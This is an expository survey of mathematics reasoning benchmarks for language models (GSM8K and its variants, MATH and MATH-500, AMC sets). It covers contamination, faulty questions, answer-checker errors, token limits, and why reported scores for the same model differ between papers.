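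Solving a GSM8K problem requires understanding the story as well as getting each step right, so a benchmark with shorter solutions doesn't necessarily give a higher score. The kennel example shows how a model can do the arithmetic perfectly and still fail because it misunderstands the problem. R1-Distill 1.5B may be weaker at reading everyday stories because it is a specialized mathematics model.

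The model also writes less on GSM8K, averaging 987 tokens against 4,627 on MATH-500, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for its score there. One method in the comparison doubled the length of the model's GSM8K responses and raised the score to 84.7%. Feng and colleagues' own method cut the length by almost two thirds and still raised the score to 80.3%.

### Questions with no right answer

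Some of the last few points on GSM8K are out of reach because the questions are faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave 300 randomly chosen test problems to several frontier models and inspected by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly posed, and corrected the reference answer of one more. These 27 problems are 9% of the sample (95% interval roughly 6% to 12%), although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 5%.

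In one of the rejected problems, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in eight stalls. With ten stalls the answer is 8 × 24 = 192, and with twenty it is 8 × 22 = 176.

The 9% is much higher than the 1.7% from 2021, partly because the two checks counted different things. The 2021 check caught a problem only when two people gave different answers, and two people can easily read an ambiguous sentence the same way. The later check could also miss faults, since nobody inspected a problem if every model gave the reference answer.

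Frontier models were getting only about 5% of GSM8K wrong, a smaller share than the faulty questions make up. They must therefore have matched the reference answer on many of the faulty questions, either by reading them as the writer did or by having seen them in training. So a model that scores 95% may still have failed some sound problems.

Faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned. They do not give a separate figure for GSM8K. Even after cleaning, most benchmarks had no model with a perfect score, and frontier models still failed some elementary word problems.

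Small models can also run out of tokens on vague questions. Vincebye and SafeAnd (2026) tested two small models on 200 GSM8K problems in *Spark-X2.5 Math Reasoning*, with results posted on Hugging Face. In one problem, a father buys candles for the birthdays of two sons, aged 12 and 8, and the solver has to assume one candle per year of age. The 4-billion-parameter model considered this and other readings until it reached its 1,024-token limit without answering. Raising the limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 35% to 42%.

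### Newly written problems: GSM1k

Because GSM8K's test problems have been public since 2021, a high score may come partly from memorization. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. Writers saw three GSM8K examples at a time and had to produce an original problem with the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Reviewers solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any on which the answers differed, then dropped more until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

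GSM8K and GSM1k seem well matched in difficulty. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models that predate GSM8K, or nearly do, performed about equally well on both sets.

Many later models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The table shows the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k with each of the two prompts.

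| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop, main prompt | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 32.5% | 30.2% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Phi-3 Mini 128k | 75.7% | 74.6% | 1.1 points | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |

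With the main prompt, the scores of 2024's frontier models barely dropped between GSM8K and GSM1k. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models learn to solve such problems in general, even if they have seen the GSM8K problems. They note that Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and that a company would be unlikely to protect only one of its models from contamination.

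The contrast is less clear with the other prompt, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy drops more than Llama 3 8B's. The standard error of a drop is between 1 and 2 points, so changes of 3 or 4 points between prompts are partly noise. Some drops are still reliable. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained heavily on mathematics, lost about 7 points with both prompts.

Memorization explains only part of the drop in accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to lose more accuracy, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. Math-Shepherd's accuracy dropped a lot even though it didn't assign the test problems a high probability. The Llemma models' accuracy hardly dropped, even though their public training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training it on similar problems.

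Even the small models whose scores dropped most on GSM1k could solve new problems. Phi-2, a Microsoft model with under 3 billion parameters, scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, a relative drop of about a tenth. It still solved half of the GSM1k problems, nearly as many as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### Changed names, numbers and clauses: GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, instead turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 variants. The solution method stays the same across a problem's variants, so a model that can apply it should solve nearly all of them. Other versions added one or two clauses that made the solution longer. A version called NoOp added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

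| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini 128k | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the problems made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered most models' scores by a few points. Making the problems longer separated small models from frontier ones much more. Adding two clauses to each problem cut Phi-3 Mini's accuracy by more than half, while the accuracy of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did not fall.

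The irrelevant clause lowered every model's accuracy. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models copy reasoning patterns from their training data and do not reason logically. One objection is that schoolbook problems seldom contain useless facts, so a solver may reasonably assume that every fact is needed. That could excuse the kiwi answer, but not o1-preview's error on a problem about today's price of school supplies, which also mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of the correct $291.

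The drop from new names and numbers has drawn the most criticism. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that the statistical test behind it treated a model's score on the 100 original problems as exact, although a score of 87% on 100 problems has a standard error of more than 3 points. With a test that allows for this error, the drops are not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their own assumptions but conceded that this result follows from their critics' assumptions.

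In May 2026 Długosz and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. Their statistical model gave each template its own difficulty, and they checked it on 2,000 random resamplings of the templates. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. They also found that the new variants contain larger numbers than the original problems, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to avoid. Controlling for number size removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

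The 8 affected models were then tested with four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program to do the arithmetic. Five models no longer showed a significant drop with any of the four prompts. The other three, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Phi-3.5 Mini, still showed one in a few cases. All three have under 4 billion parameters.

Taken together, the small drops may still be meaningful, since 21 of the original 25 models scored higher on the old problems. But all 25 were tested on the same 100 problems, so if those happened to be easy or had smaller numbers, every model would have scored higher.

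Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models and the versions with extra clauses, so the largest drops in the 2024 study remain valid as a record of how models performed then. In the November 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, the best commercial models still sometimes failed a close variant of an easy question they had answered correctly, but far less often.

### What a GSM8K score predicts

Sassella and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano compared the Italian model EngGPT2 with fifteen others on GSM8K and both AIME exams. Six of the sixteen models scored 0.0% on both AIME exams. Five of those six scored between 9% and 69% on GSM8K, but the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 85.7%. The table shows seven of the models, with AIME scores averaged over eight answers per problem.

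| Model | Reasoning model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | yes | 94.3% | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 90.7% | 18.3% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | yes | 86.8% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| EngGPT2 16B | yes | 86.3% | 42.5% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | no | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 81.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | no | 75.1% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

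Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B score a point apart on GSM8K but about 60 points apart on AIME. All five reasoning models in the full comparison scored above 30% on both AIME exams, and none of the others reached 27%. GSM8K doesn't separate the two groups, since Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, beat two of the reasoning models on it.

The zeros are not mainly caused by the answer checker. Sassella and colleagues read responses from which the program had failed to extract an answer, and nearly all of them were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's true success rate may still be slightly above zero. For several models, the average accuracy over eight answers equals the share of problems solved at least once, so the eight answers were probably identical. If the same is true of Llama, its zero comes from one attempt at each of 60 problems, and a true success rate of up to 5% could produce that.

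A model that scores higher on GSM8K can score lower on harder mathematics. In tests by Feng and colleagues, R1-Distill 1.5B scored 28.3% on AIME 2024 and Llama 3.1 8B solved no problems, but R1-Distill was about 10 points behind Llama on GSM8K.

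## MATH and MATH-500, problems graded by difficulty

MATH labels every problem with a difficulty from 1 to 5, so a reader can see where in the range a model starts to fail. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school contests, including the AMC and AIME, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra and precalculus. The difficulty levels follow those of AoPS (Art of Problem Solving), a website for contest mathematics. Within each subject, level 1 problems are easy for people and level 5 problems are hard. The first few problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

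A MATH answer may be a fraction, an interval or an algebraic expression, whereas a GSM8K answer is nearly always a whole number. One easy MATH problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones, and the answer is 7. A harder one is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, which is (1 − √2)/2.

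The 2021 models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. The best score came from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%. No model scored above 15% even on level 1, the easiest, and making the models write out a solution first lowered their accuracy. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued. This forecast was even further from the truth than the one for GSM8K. In 2025, Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 71.8% on MATH-500 before any special training in reasoning.

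Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, missing two because of arithmetic mistakes. A sample of 20 problems gives only a rough idea of human performance.

### From 5,000 test problems to 500

MATH-500 is a by-product of OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a project in which researchers paid people to mark individual steps in models' solutions. Because they needed marks on many solutions to each problem, the researchers worried that a model would overfit to the 7,500 training problems. They moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and tested only on the remaining 500. They chose the 500 uniformly at random, and the mix of levels and subjects closely matches that of the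 full test set.

MATH-500 probably caught on because OpenAI published the list of problems, Hugging Face hosts a ready-made copy, and a run takes a tenth of the computation needed for all 5,000 problems. Models that have trained on the other 4,500 also cannot be fairly tested on them. Results on MATH-500 are noisier, with a standard error about three times that of the full set.

Some evaluators still use the older test set. The research group Epoch AI tests models on the set's 1,324 level-5 problems, according to its *MATH Level 5*. About nine in ten of those must be among the problems that OpenAI moved into training, so training on OpenAI's enlarged set will inflate a model's score.

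### Pass@1 by level

Accuracy falls steeply as the level rises. Three small models in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) averaged 67.1% on level 1 of MATH and 17.9% on level 5. Under the simple step formula above, a drop this large would occur if level-5 solutions had about four times as many steps as level-1 solutions, for any fixed accuracy per step. Subject mattered almost as much. The models averaged 60.4% on prealgebra and 15.7% on precalculus.

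The next table compares small and large models on MATH-500. The first two columns of scores come from *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026), which compares a 32-layer model, a depth typical of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter model. The other two come from Sheikh's *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) and show Qwen3.5 9B Base first when it had to answer almost immediately and then when it reasoned at length.

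| Level | 32-layer model | 70B model | Qwen3.5 9B, immediate answer | Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 62.8% | 58% (levels 1 and 2) | 100% (levels 1 and 2) |
| 2 | 48.9% | 54.4% | | |
| 3 | 30.5% | 43.8% | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 20.3% | 27.3% | 17% | 88% |
| 5 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 8% | 62% |

The scores in the first two columns are low for models tested in 2026, so how they change with difficulty is more informative than their absolute values. The larger model leads by 13 points at level 3 and by 4 at level 5. At level 1 it is slightly behind, but only by one problem. *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2026) notes that MATH-500 has only 43 problems at that level.

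Sheikh's figures come from a small trial run and are consistent with a sample of about 24 problems per row, which would give the 62% at level 5 a standard error of 10 points. The trial also seems to have cut responses off at 6,144 tokens, and level-5 responses were long, with a median of 2,900 tokens compared with 850 for the easiest levels.

In the main test, Sheikh used the 221 problems at levels 3 to 5 with whole-number answers, took four responses to each and counted how many were both finished and correct within a given limit:

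| Token limit | Qwen3.5 9B Base, levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 67.2% |
| 4,096 | 79.6% |
| 8,192 | 88.3% |
| 16,384 | 94.7% |

At the highest token limit, 5.3% of responses failed, including 5.1% that ran out of tokens, so the model almost never finished a solution and got it wrong. Some of the unfinished responses may have been repeating the same steps, and a higher limit would not have helped those. But for this model, the difficulty of a MATH problem depends largely on how much it has to write.

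A larger model from the same family, with 35 billion parameters and about 3 billion active at a time, scored 96.0% on the same problems. With only 221 problems, a 1.3-point lead is too small to show that one model is better.

### How a checker marks an answer

Suppose the reference answer is (1 − √2)/2, as in the problem about x² + 2x = i. A typical answer checker works like this:

1. It finds the last box in the response and reads what is inside. Fractions contain braces of their own, so a program that stops at the first closing brace reads only part of the answer. If there is no box, or the response ends before the box closes, the answer counts as wrong.
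2. It deletes spaces, units, currency signs and other marks that should not matter, and rewrites different commands for a fraction as one.
3. It compares the two strings of characters. A response of (1 − √2)/2 passes here.
4. If the strings differ, an algebra program turns both into expressions and tests whether they are equal in value. A response of 1/2 − √2/2 passes here. A response of −0.207 is only approximately equal, so it fails unless the checker tolerates rounding.

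The original MATH checker compared answers as strings, with a list of exceptions such as treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Hendrycks and colleagues made this workable by writing the reference answers to fixed rules, such as simplified fractions for probabilities and polynomials in decreasing order of degree. Newer evaluations usually also check whether answers are algebraically equivalent. *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (2026), for example, uses a program called Math-Verify and marks as wrong any answer the program cannot parse.

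Epoch AI marks each response by string comparison, with an algebra program, and with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. String comparison accepts two spellings of the same fraction, but the algebra program is needed to match 5/2 with 2.5. The language model checks whether the answers agree, and Epoch AI uses its results for most published plots. The model can handle answers that the programs can't, but it can also make mistakes.

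Each clean-up rule can cause new errors. If a program simply deletes percent signs, 50% becomes 50 and no longer matches 0.5. Intervals also cause trouble, because (0, 1) can also mean a point, and an algebra program cannot subtract one interval from another as it would two numbers. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, a Microsoft report on training a small model, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that automatic checkers sometimes reject correct answers to complex problems. When preparing training data, they had GPT-4o mini recheck every response the program had marked wrong. This recovers correct answers but does not catch wrong ones that the program accepted.

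Checker errors distort comparisons most when they affect one model more than another. In the tests for *Concise-9B* (2026), a model trained to reason more briefly, the checker rejected eight of the model's correct choices because they were inside a text command within the box, but rejected none of Qwen3.5 9B's answers for this reason. Eight such errors on MATH-500 would lower accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, and averaging repeated runs would not remove the error.

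Sheikh avoided most of these difficulties by keeping only the problems with whole-number answers, which appear to be 311 of the 500. The checker correctly read all 311 reference answers, along with 30 made-up examples and 20 real responses that Sheikh inspected by hand. But the shortened test leaves out the fractions and expressions that distinguish MATH from GSM8K.

### One model at 83.9% and 66.0%

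Xu and colleagues report that R1-Distill 1.5B scores 83.9% on MATH-500, while Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report 66.0% in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*. Both groups call their measure pass@1.

Xu and colleagues took the 83.9% from DeepSeek's own report on R1, so their test settings did not affect it. The re-evaluated score of 84.9% supports DeepSeek's figure, as does the 84.0% that Feng and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues ran the model themselves, with 64 answers per problem. That is 32,000 answers to the same 500 problems, so chance accounts for less than half a point of the 18-point gap.

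The settings differ in at least two ways. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, while DeepSeek averaged its 64 answers at 0.6. A change of 0.1 is unlikely to lower accuracy by 18 points, particularly since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that higher temperatures tended to help.

The token limit matters more. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens, and Lin and colleagues list a maximum of 8,192. An appendix to their paper implies 4,096, but one version of the model averaged 4,125 tokens per response on AIME 2025, which is impossible under that limit. In Sheikh's test, reducing the limit from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 lowered Qwen3.5 9B Base's score by 6.4 points on the harder part of MATH-500. R1-Distill 1.5B could lose more, but its longest responses are usually wrong, so cutting them off should lose fewer correct answers than one might expect.

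Lin and colleagues' other results suggest a second cause. Their pass@64 for R1-Distill 1.5B is only 85.0%, about what other teams get from a single attempt. The model failed all 64 attempts on the other 15% of the problems. That could happen if all its solutions to those problems were too long, or if the checker could not read the format of its answers.

Llama 3.2 3B writes much shorter responses than R1-Distill. Lin and colleagues measured its pass@1 on MATH-500 at 24.9% and its pass@64 at only 32.5%, while Xu and colleagues reported a pass@1 of 44.4%. After reinforcement learning, its responses averaged about 1,000 tokens, so the 8,192-token limit is unlikely to explain the low score. The prompt or the checker is a more likely reason, and either could also have lowered R1-Distill's score.

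However, the checker cannot be rejecting every answer on a large part of the benchmark, because the larger Qwen3 14B, after training with Lin and colleagues' method, solved 92.7% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. If the checker is at fault, the problem must be mainly in how particular models format their answers. The paper doesn't give enough detail to settle this.

The 84% is the better measure of what R1-Distill 1.5B can do. The 66.0% is still a usable baseline for comparing the paper's training methods, because the paper used the same test for all of them. But some of the gains may come from learning to fit the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score from 66.0% to 68.9%, and a model can gain that much by finishing within the limit more often or by writing answers in a form the checker accepts.

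### Near-copies and altered problems

MATH's problems and worked solutions have been public since 2021, and many come from much older contests, so keeping them out of training data is difficult. OpenAI's researchers searched their training text for matching strings of words but offered no strong guarantee that this had worked. Near-copies are especially hard to catch. Concise-9B's developers first removed test problems whose text matched a training problem, then looked for looser overlaps with the problems they had actually trained on. The second search led them to drop 38 more problems from their two main test collections, most of them apparently MATH problems that closely resembled training problems. The same search for a 4-billion-parameter version flagged 16 MATH problems.

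These counts don't show how many points contamination adds to a score. One way to find out is to change the problems and see whether accuracy falls, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did with GSM8K. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) reports what happened when researchers rewrote abstract contest problems as practical situations. On the easiest of the paper's three problem sets, the loss shrank as the models grew:

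| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.4% | 42.6% | 32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.1% | 67.4% | 20% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.9% | 78.8% | 13% |

Qwen3 8B lost 11% and Qwen3 32B lost 10%. Memorization could explain these drops, but so could the extra reading, which also gives small models trouble on GSM8K.

MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark, makes deeper changes to MATH problems, so that the original solution method no longer works. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites drops of 16.5% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 12.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both were strong reasoning models at the time, so this weakness was not confined to small models. Memorization may not explain the whole drop, since the new problems may be harder even for someone who has seen neither version.

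### Ten examples and a 27-point gain

Yang and colleagues also questioned how much small models learn from training on worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions, on ten solutions written by its instruction-trained version. The base model's MATH-500 score rose from 54.2% to 81.2%. Five other random sets of ten solutions gave similar scores, averaging 81.0%.

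They then damaged the ten examples in various ways and trained the base model again:

| Ten training examples | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| none (base model) | 54.2% |
| correct solutions | 81.2% |
| solutions with wrong final answers | 79.2% |
| solutions with the steps disrupted | 69.8% |
| solutions containing garbled characters | 64.4% |
| solutions to different problems | 48.4% |
| final answers only | 16.8% |

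Since wrong answers worked almost as well as right ones, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model had mostly learned to imitate the layout of a worked solution. They think gains from this kind of training lead people to overestimate small models' reasoning.

The first half of that argument is convincing, since nobody learns contest mathematics from ten examples. But then the model must already have been able to solve most of the problems, which means that 54.2% was too low a measure of its ability, not that 81.2% was too high. The experiment undermines the claim that training created the ability.

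Sheikh found the same thing with a newer model. Qwen3.5 9B Base solved 74.7% of the 221 problems when it wrote the whole response itself, and it opened a reasoning section in only 39% of those responses. When the evaluator began the response with the marker that opens that section, the model solved 94.7%. Training on 4,480 of its own correct solutions raised its score without the supplied marker to 94.1% and did not change its score with it.

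The damaged examples also show that layout isn't the only thing that matters. Accuracy was 17 points lower with garbled characters than with clean solutions. When the solutions belonged to different problems, the model scored lower on MATH-500 than it had at the start, although Yang and colleagues count this version as an improvement because its average over five benchmarks rose.

Training on a few good examples does not help every small model. When Xu and colleagues trained Phi-4-Mini on two well-known sets, each with at most a thousand worked solutions, its MATH-500 score fell from 71.8% to 57.8% with one and 47.0% with the other. It improved only with far more data. The team collected about 10 million responses to 1.6 million problems and trained the model on them in stages. Its score rose to 82.9% after the first stage of training on worked solutions, 89.3% after the second, 93.6% after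 training on pairs of right and wrong answers, and 94.6% after reinforcement learning.

Those 1.6 million problems come largely from public collections, so some of them probably resemble MATH's test problems. But the same training raised Phi-4-Mini's score on AIME 2024 from 10.0% to 57.5%, and a better layout is unlikely to account for a gain that large.

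## The AMC set and multiple-choice contest problems

Many of the problems in MATH come from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), but students taking the contests choose from five answers. The contests date from 1950, and the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) reports more than 300,000 participants a year in over 30 countries. The AMC 8 is for middle-school students, the AMC 10 is for students up to grade 10, and the AMC 12 is for students up to grade 12 and covers the whole high-school curriculum except calculus. Students have 75 minutes to answer 25 questions on the AMC 10 or 12, without a calculator (MAA, *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual*, 2025). Those who do well go on to AIME.

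The AMC 12 gives 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and none for a wrong answer, according to Art of Problem Solving's *2023 AMC 12A Problems*. A random guess among the five choices earns 1.2 points on average, so a student with no idea does better to leave the question blank. Pass@1 gives no credit for a blank. A student who solves 10 questions and skips the other 15 gets 82.5 of the 150 points, or 55%, while a model that solves the same 10 and fails the rest has a pass@1 of 40%.

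### From exam paper to benchmark

The benchmark began as a practice set for a team competing for the AIMO Progress Prize, a contest for AI models on olympiad-style problems. The team wanted recent problems with whole-number answers, like those in the contest. According to Hugging Face's *AIMO Validation AMC*, the team took AMC 12 problems from the Art of Problem Solving wiki, using only the 2022 and 2023 contests to avoid overlap with MATH. The A and B papers from those two years gave the team 100 problems to start from.

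The team deleted the options and rewrote any problem whose answer was not a whole number. One problem asks for the probability that Flora the frog, who jumps along the number line at random, ever lands on 10, which is 1/2. The new version asks for the probability as a fraction m/n and then for m + n, so the reference answer is 3. About a quarter of the 2023 problems have a rewritten ending like this. The change adds a small step that a model can get wrong, and a wrong answer occasionally gets marked correct, since 2/1 would also give 3.

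The team rejected problems it could not rewrite. For example, a question that asks which of five statements is true makes no sense without the statements. This left 83 problems, 43 from 2022 and 40 from 2023. Most papers call the 2023 set AMC 2023 or AMC23, and *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* already gave scores out of 40 in September 2024.

According to the numbering in Hugging Face's copy, the ten missing problems from 2023 are 9, 15 and 18 of the A paper and 15, 18 to 22 and 25 of the B paper. AMC papers run roughly from easy to hard, and most of the missing problems come late, so the benchmark is somewhat easier than the contest. Problems 1 to 14 make up 56% of the two papers but 68% of the benchmark.

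### Different sets under one name

Other teams have built AMC sets with different rules. The evaluation package EvalScope includes a set called *AMC*, with 134 problems from 2022 to 2024. Its documentation describes them as multiple-choice, but the prompt contains no options. The answers keep their original form, so the first problem's answer is 109/33, while in the AIMO version it is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 142. *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026), a paper on correcting small models' reasoning as they write, reports scores on a set called AMC24. Every score is a multiple of 1/45, so the set probably has 45 problems, like EvalScope's 2024 subset.

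| Set | Contests | Problems | Form of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO Validation AMC | 2022 and 2023 | 83 | whole numbers |
| AMC 2023 (AMC23) | 2023 | 40 | whole numbers |
| EvalScope, all years | 2022 to 2024 | 134 | original form |
| EvalScope, 2023 only | 2023 | 46 | original form |
| EvalScope, 2024 only | 2024 | 45 | original form |

Two papers can therefore both report results on "AMC 2023" when one used 40 problems and the other used 46. The six extra problems are probably ones that the AIMO team found hard to rewrite, which would make the longer set harder.

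Descriptions of the 40-problem set are also unreliable. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) and *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) both describe it as a mixture of AMC 10 and AMC 12 problems, but the URLs stored with the problems lead to the AMC 12 exams. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) gives the range of answers as 0 to 999, which is the AIME range. The AMC answers include 3159, 1625 and −1, which an answer checker enforcing that range would reject.

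Papers also use different names for the score. *UnifiedPlayers* reports its AMC score as "mean@32", which is pass@1 estimated from 32 answers per problem. A reader could mistake it for pass@32, which would be much higher.

### What the options are worth

With five options, a model that guesses blindly scores 20%. If it solves a share p of the problems and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

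score = p + (1 − p)/5

A model that solves 40% of the problems and guesses at random among five choices on the rest would score 0.40 + 0.60/5 = 52% on average. One that solves 50% would score 60%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. Guessing also adds noise. On 40 problems, the first model would guess on 24 and get 4.8 of them right on average, with a standard deviation of about two problems, or 5 percentage points.

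Options also help a solver who isn't guessing. One of the 40 problems is to find the number of games in a table tennis tournament where every player plays every other player once. There are twice as many right-handers as left-handers, but left-handers win 40% more games. If right-handers win r games, the total is 2.4r, which must be a multiple of 12 because both groups' wins are whole numbers. The solution stored in Hugging Face's copy then uses the options to narrow the total to 36 or 48, the only multiples of 12 listed. Nine players play 36 games and no number of players gives 48, so the answer is 36.

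Without the options, that argument is incomplete, because a tournament of 24 players has 276 games, which is also a multiple of 12. To rule out 276, a solver has to notice that the 16 right-handers would play 120 games among themselves and so win at least 120, while the 40% condition allows them only 115. The benchmark version is harder than the one the students had, although a model that stops at the smallest total that fits still gets full marks.

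A model can still guess some answers correctly without the options. At least 17 of the 40 answers are whole numbers from 1 to 9, so a model that answered every problem with a random digit from 1 to 9 would score about 5%.

### Good at separating weak models, poor at separating strong ones

Each AMC problem is worth 2.5 percentage points, so scores are coarse. They are still useful for comparing weak models, because the set has enough easy problems that those models can solve some. Lin and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 15.4% for Llama 3.2 3B and 43.9% for Qwen2.5 3B, a difference of about 11 problems. On AIME 2025, the same models scored 0.0% and 3.4%, a difference of one problem.

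Strong models have little room left to improve on the AMC set. In 2025, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model already scored above 90%, leaving at most four problems to gain. The standard error of a single run at 90% is 4.7 points, almost half of the remaining 10 points. If another model solved two more problems, one run of each would not show whether it was actually better.

Even in 2024, model size made little difference on this set. In the Qwen team's tests of its mathematics models with greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 24 of the 40 problems, the 7-billion version 25 and the 72-billion version 28. In *AceMath* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a frontier model, solved 21, also with greedy decoding. Training aimed at contest mathematics probably explains much of the small models' advantage over Claude, but the 1.5-billion version's lead of three problems could easily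 be due to chance.

Some of the advantage may also come from memorization. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested whether models given the first 40% of a problem's text could reproduce the rest exactly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so for 42.5% of the AMC 2023 problems, compared with 25.4% of MATH-500, 30.0% of AIME 2024 and none of AIME 2025. A small Llama model did so for none of the AMC problems.

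The Qwen team tried to prevent this by removing close matches to AMC 2023 from the data for the later stages of training. But for the much larger body of text used in the first stage, its report mentions filtering only against older benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH. The wiki pages that contain the AMC problems also contain solutions, so a model that can recite a problem may have seen its answer too. R1-Distill 1.5B comes from the same family and may have inherited some of this advantage.

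The 2024 contest is a cleaner test because it took place in November 2024, after Qwen2.5's release. In *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning*, Qwen2.5 3B solved 2 of the 45 problems (4.4%) and the 7-billion-parameter version solved 9 (20.0%). Even the 72-billion version reached only 40.0%. The 3B score is about a tenth of what Lin and colleagues found for a model of the same name on AMC 2023, although that model scored much lower on MATH-500 in their test (40.6% against 67.0%).

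The drop could have causes other than contamination. If the 2024 answers keep their original form, as EvalScope's do, some are fractions or roots, which are harder for a checker to match. The 2024 problems may be more difficult, or the two teams may have used different versions of Qwen2.5 3B. But a drop from 18 of 40 problems solved to 2 of 45 is large enough that a score on AMC 2023 should not be used as a measure of performance on a new AMC paper.

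### Inconsistency and inability

Pass@k results show how much of a model's shortfall on AMC comes from inconsistency and how much from inability. Lin and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of the 40 problems and computed pass@1 and pass@64. They turned off the Qwen3 models' long reasoning mode. The last column gives the share of the gap between pass@1 and 100% that 64 attempts close.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Share of the gap closed |
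|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.4% | 22.5% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.9% | 59.0% | 27% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 50.9% | 86.4% | 72% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.4% | 92.4% | 73% |
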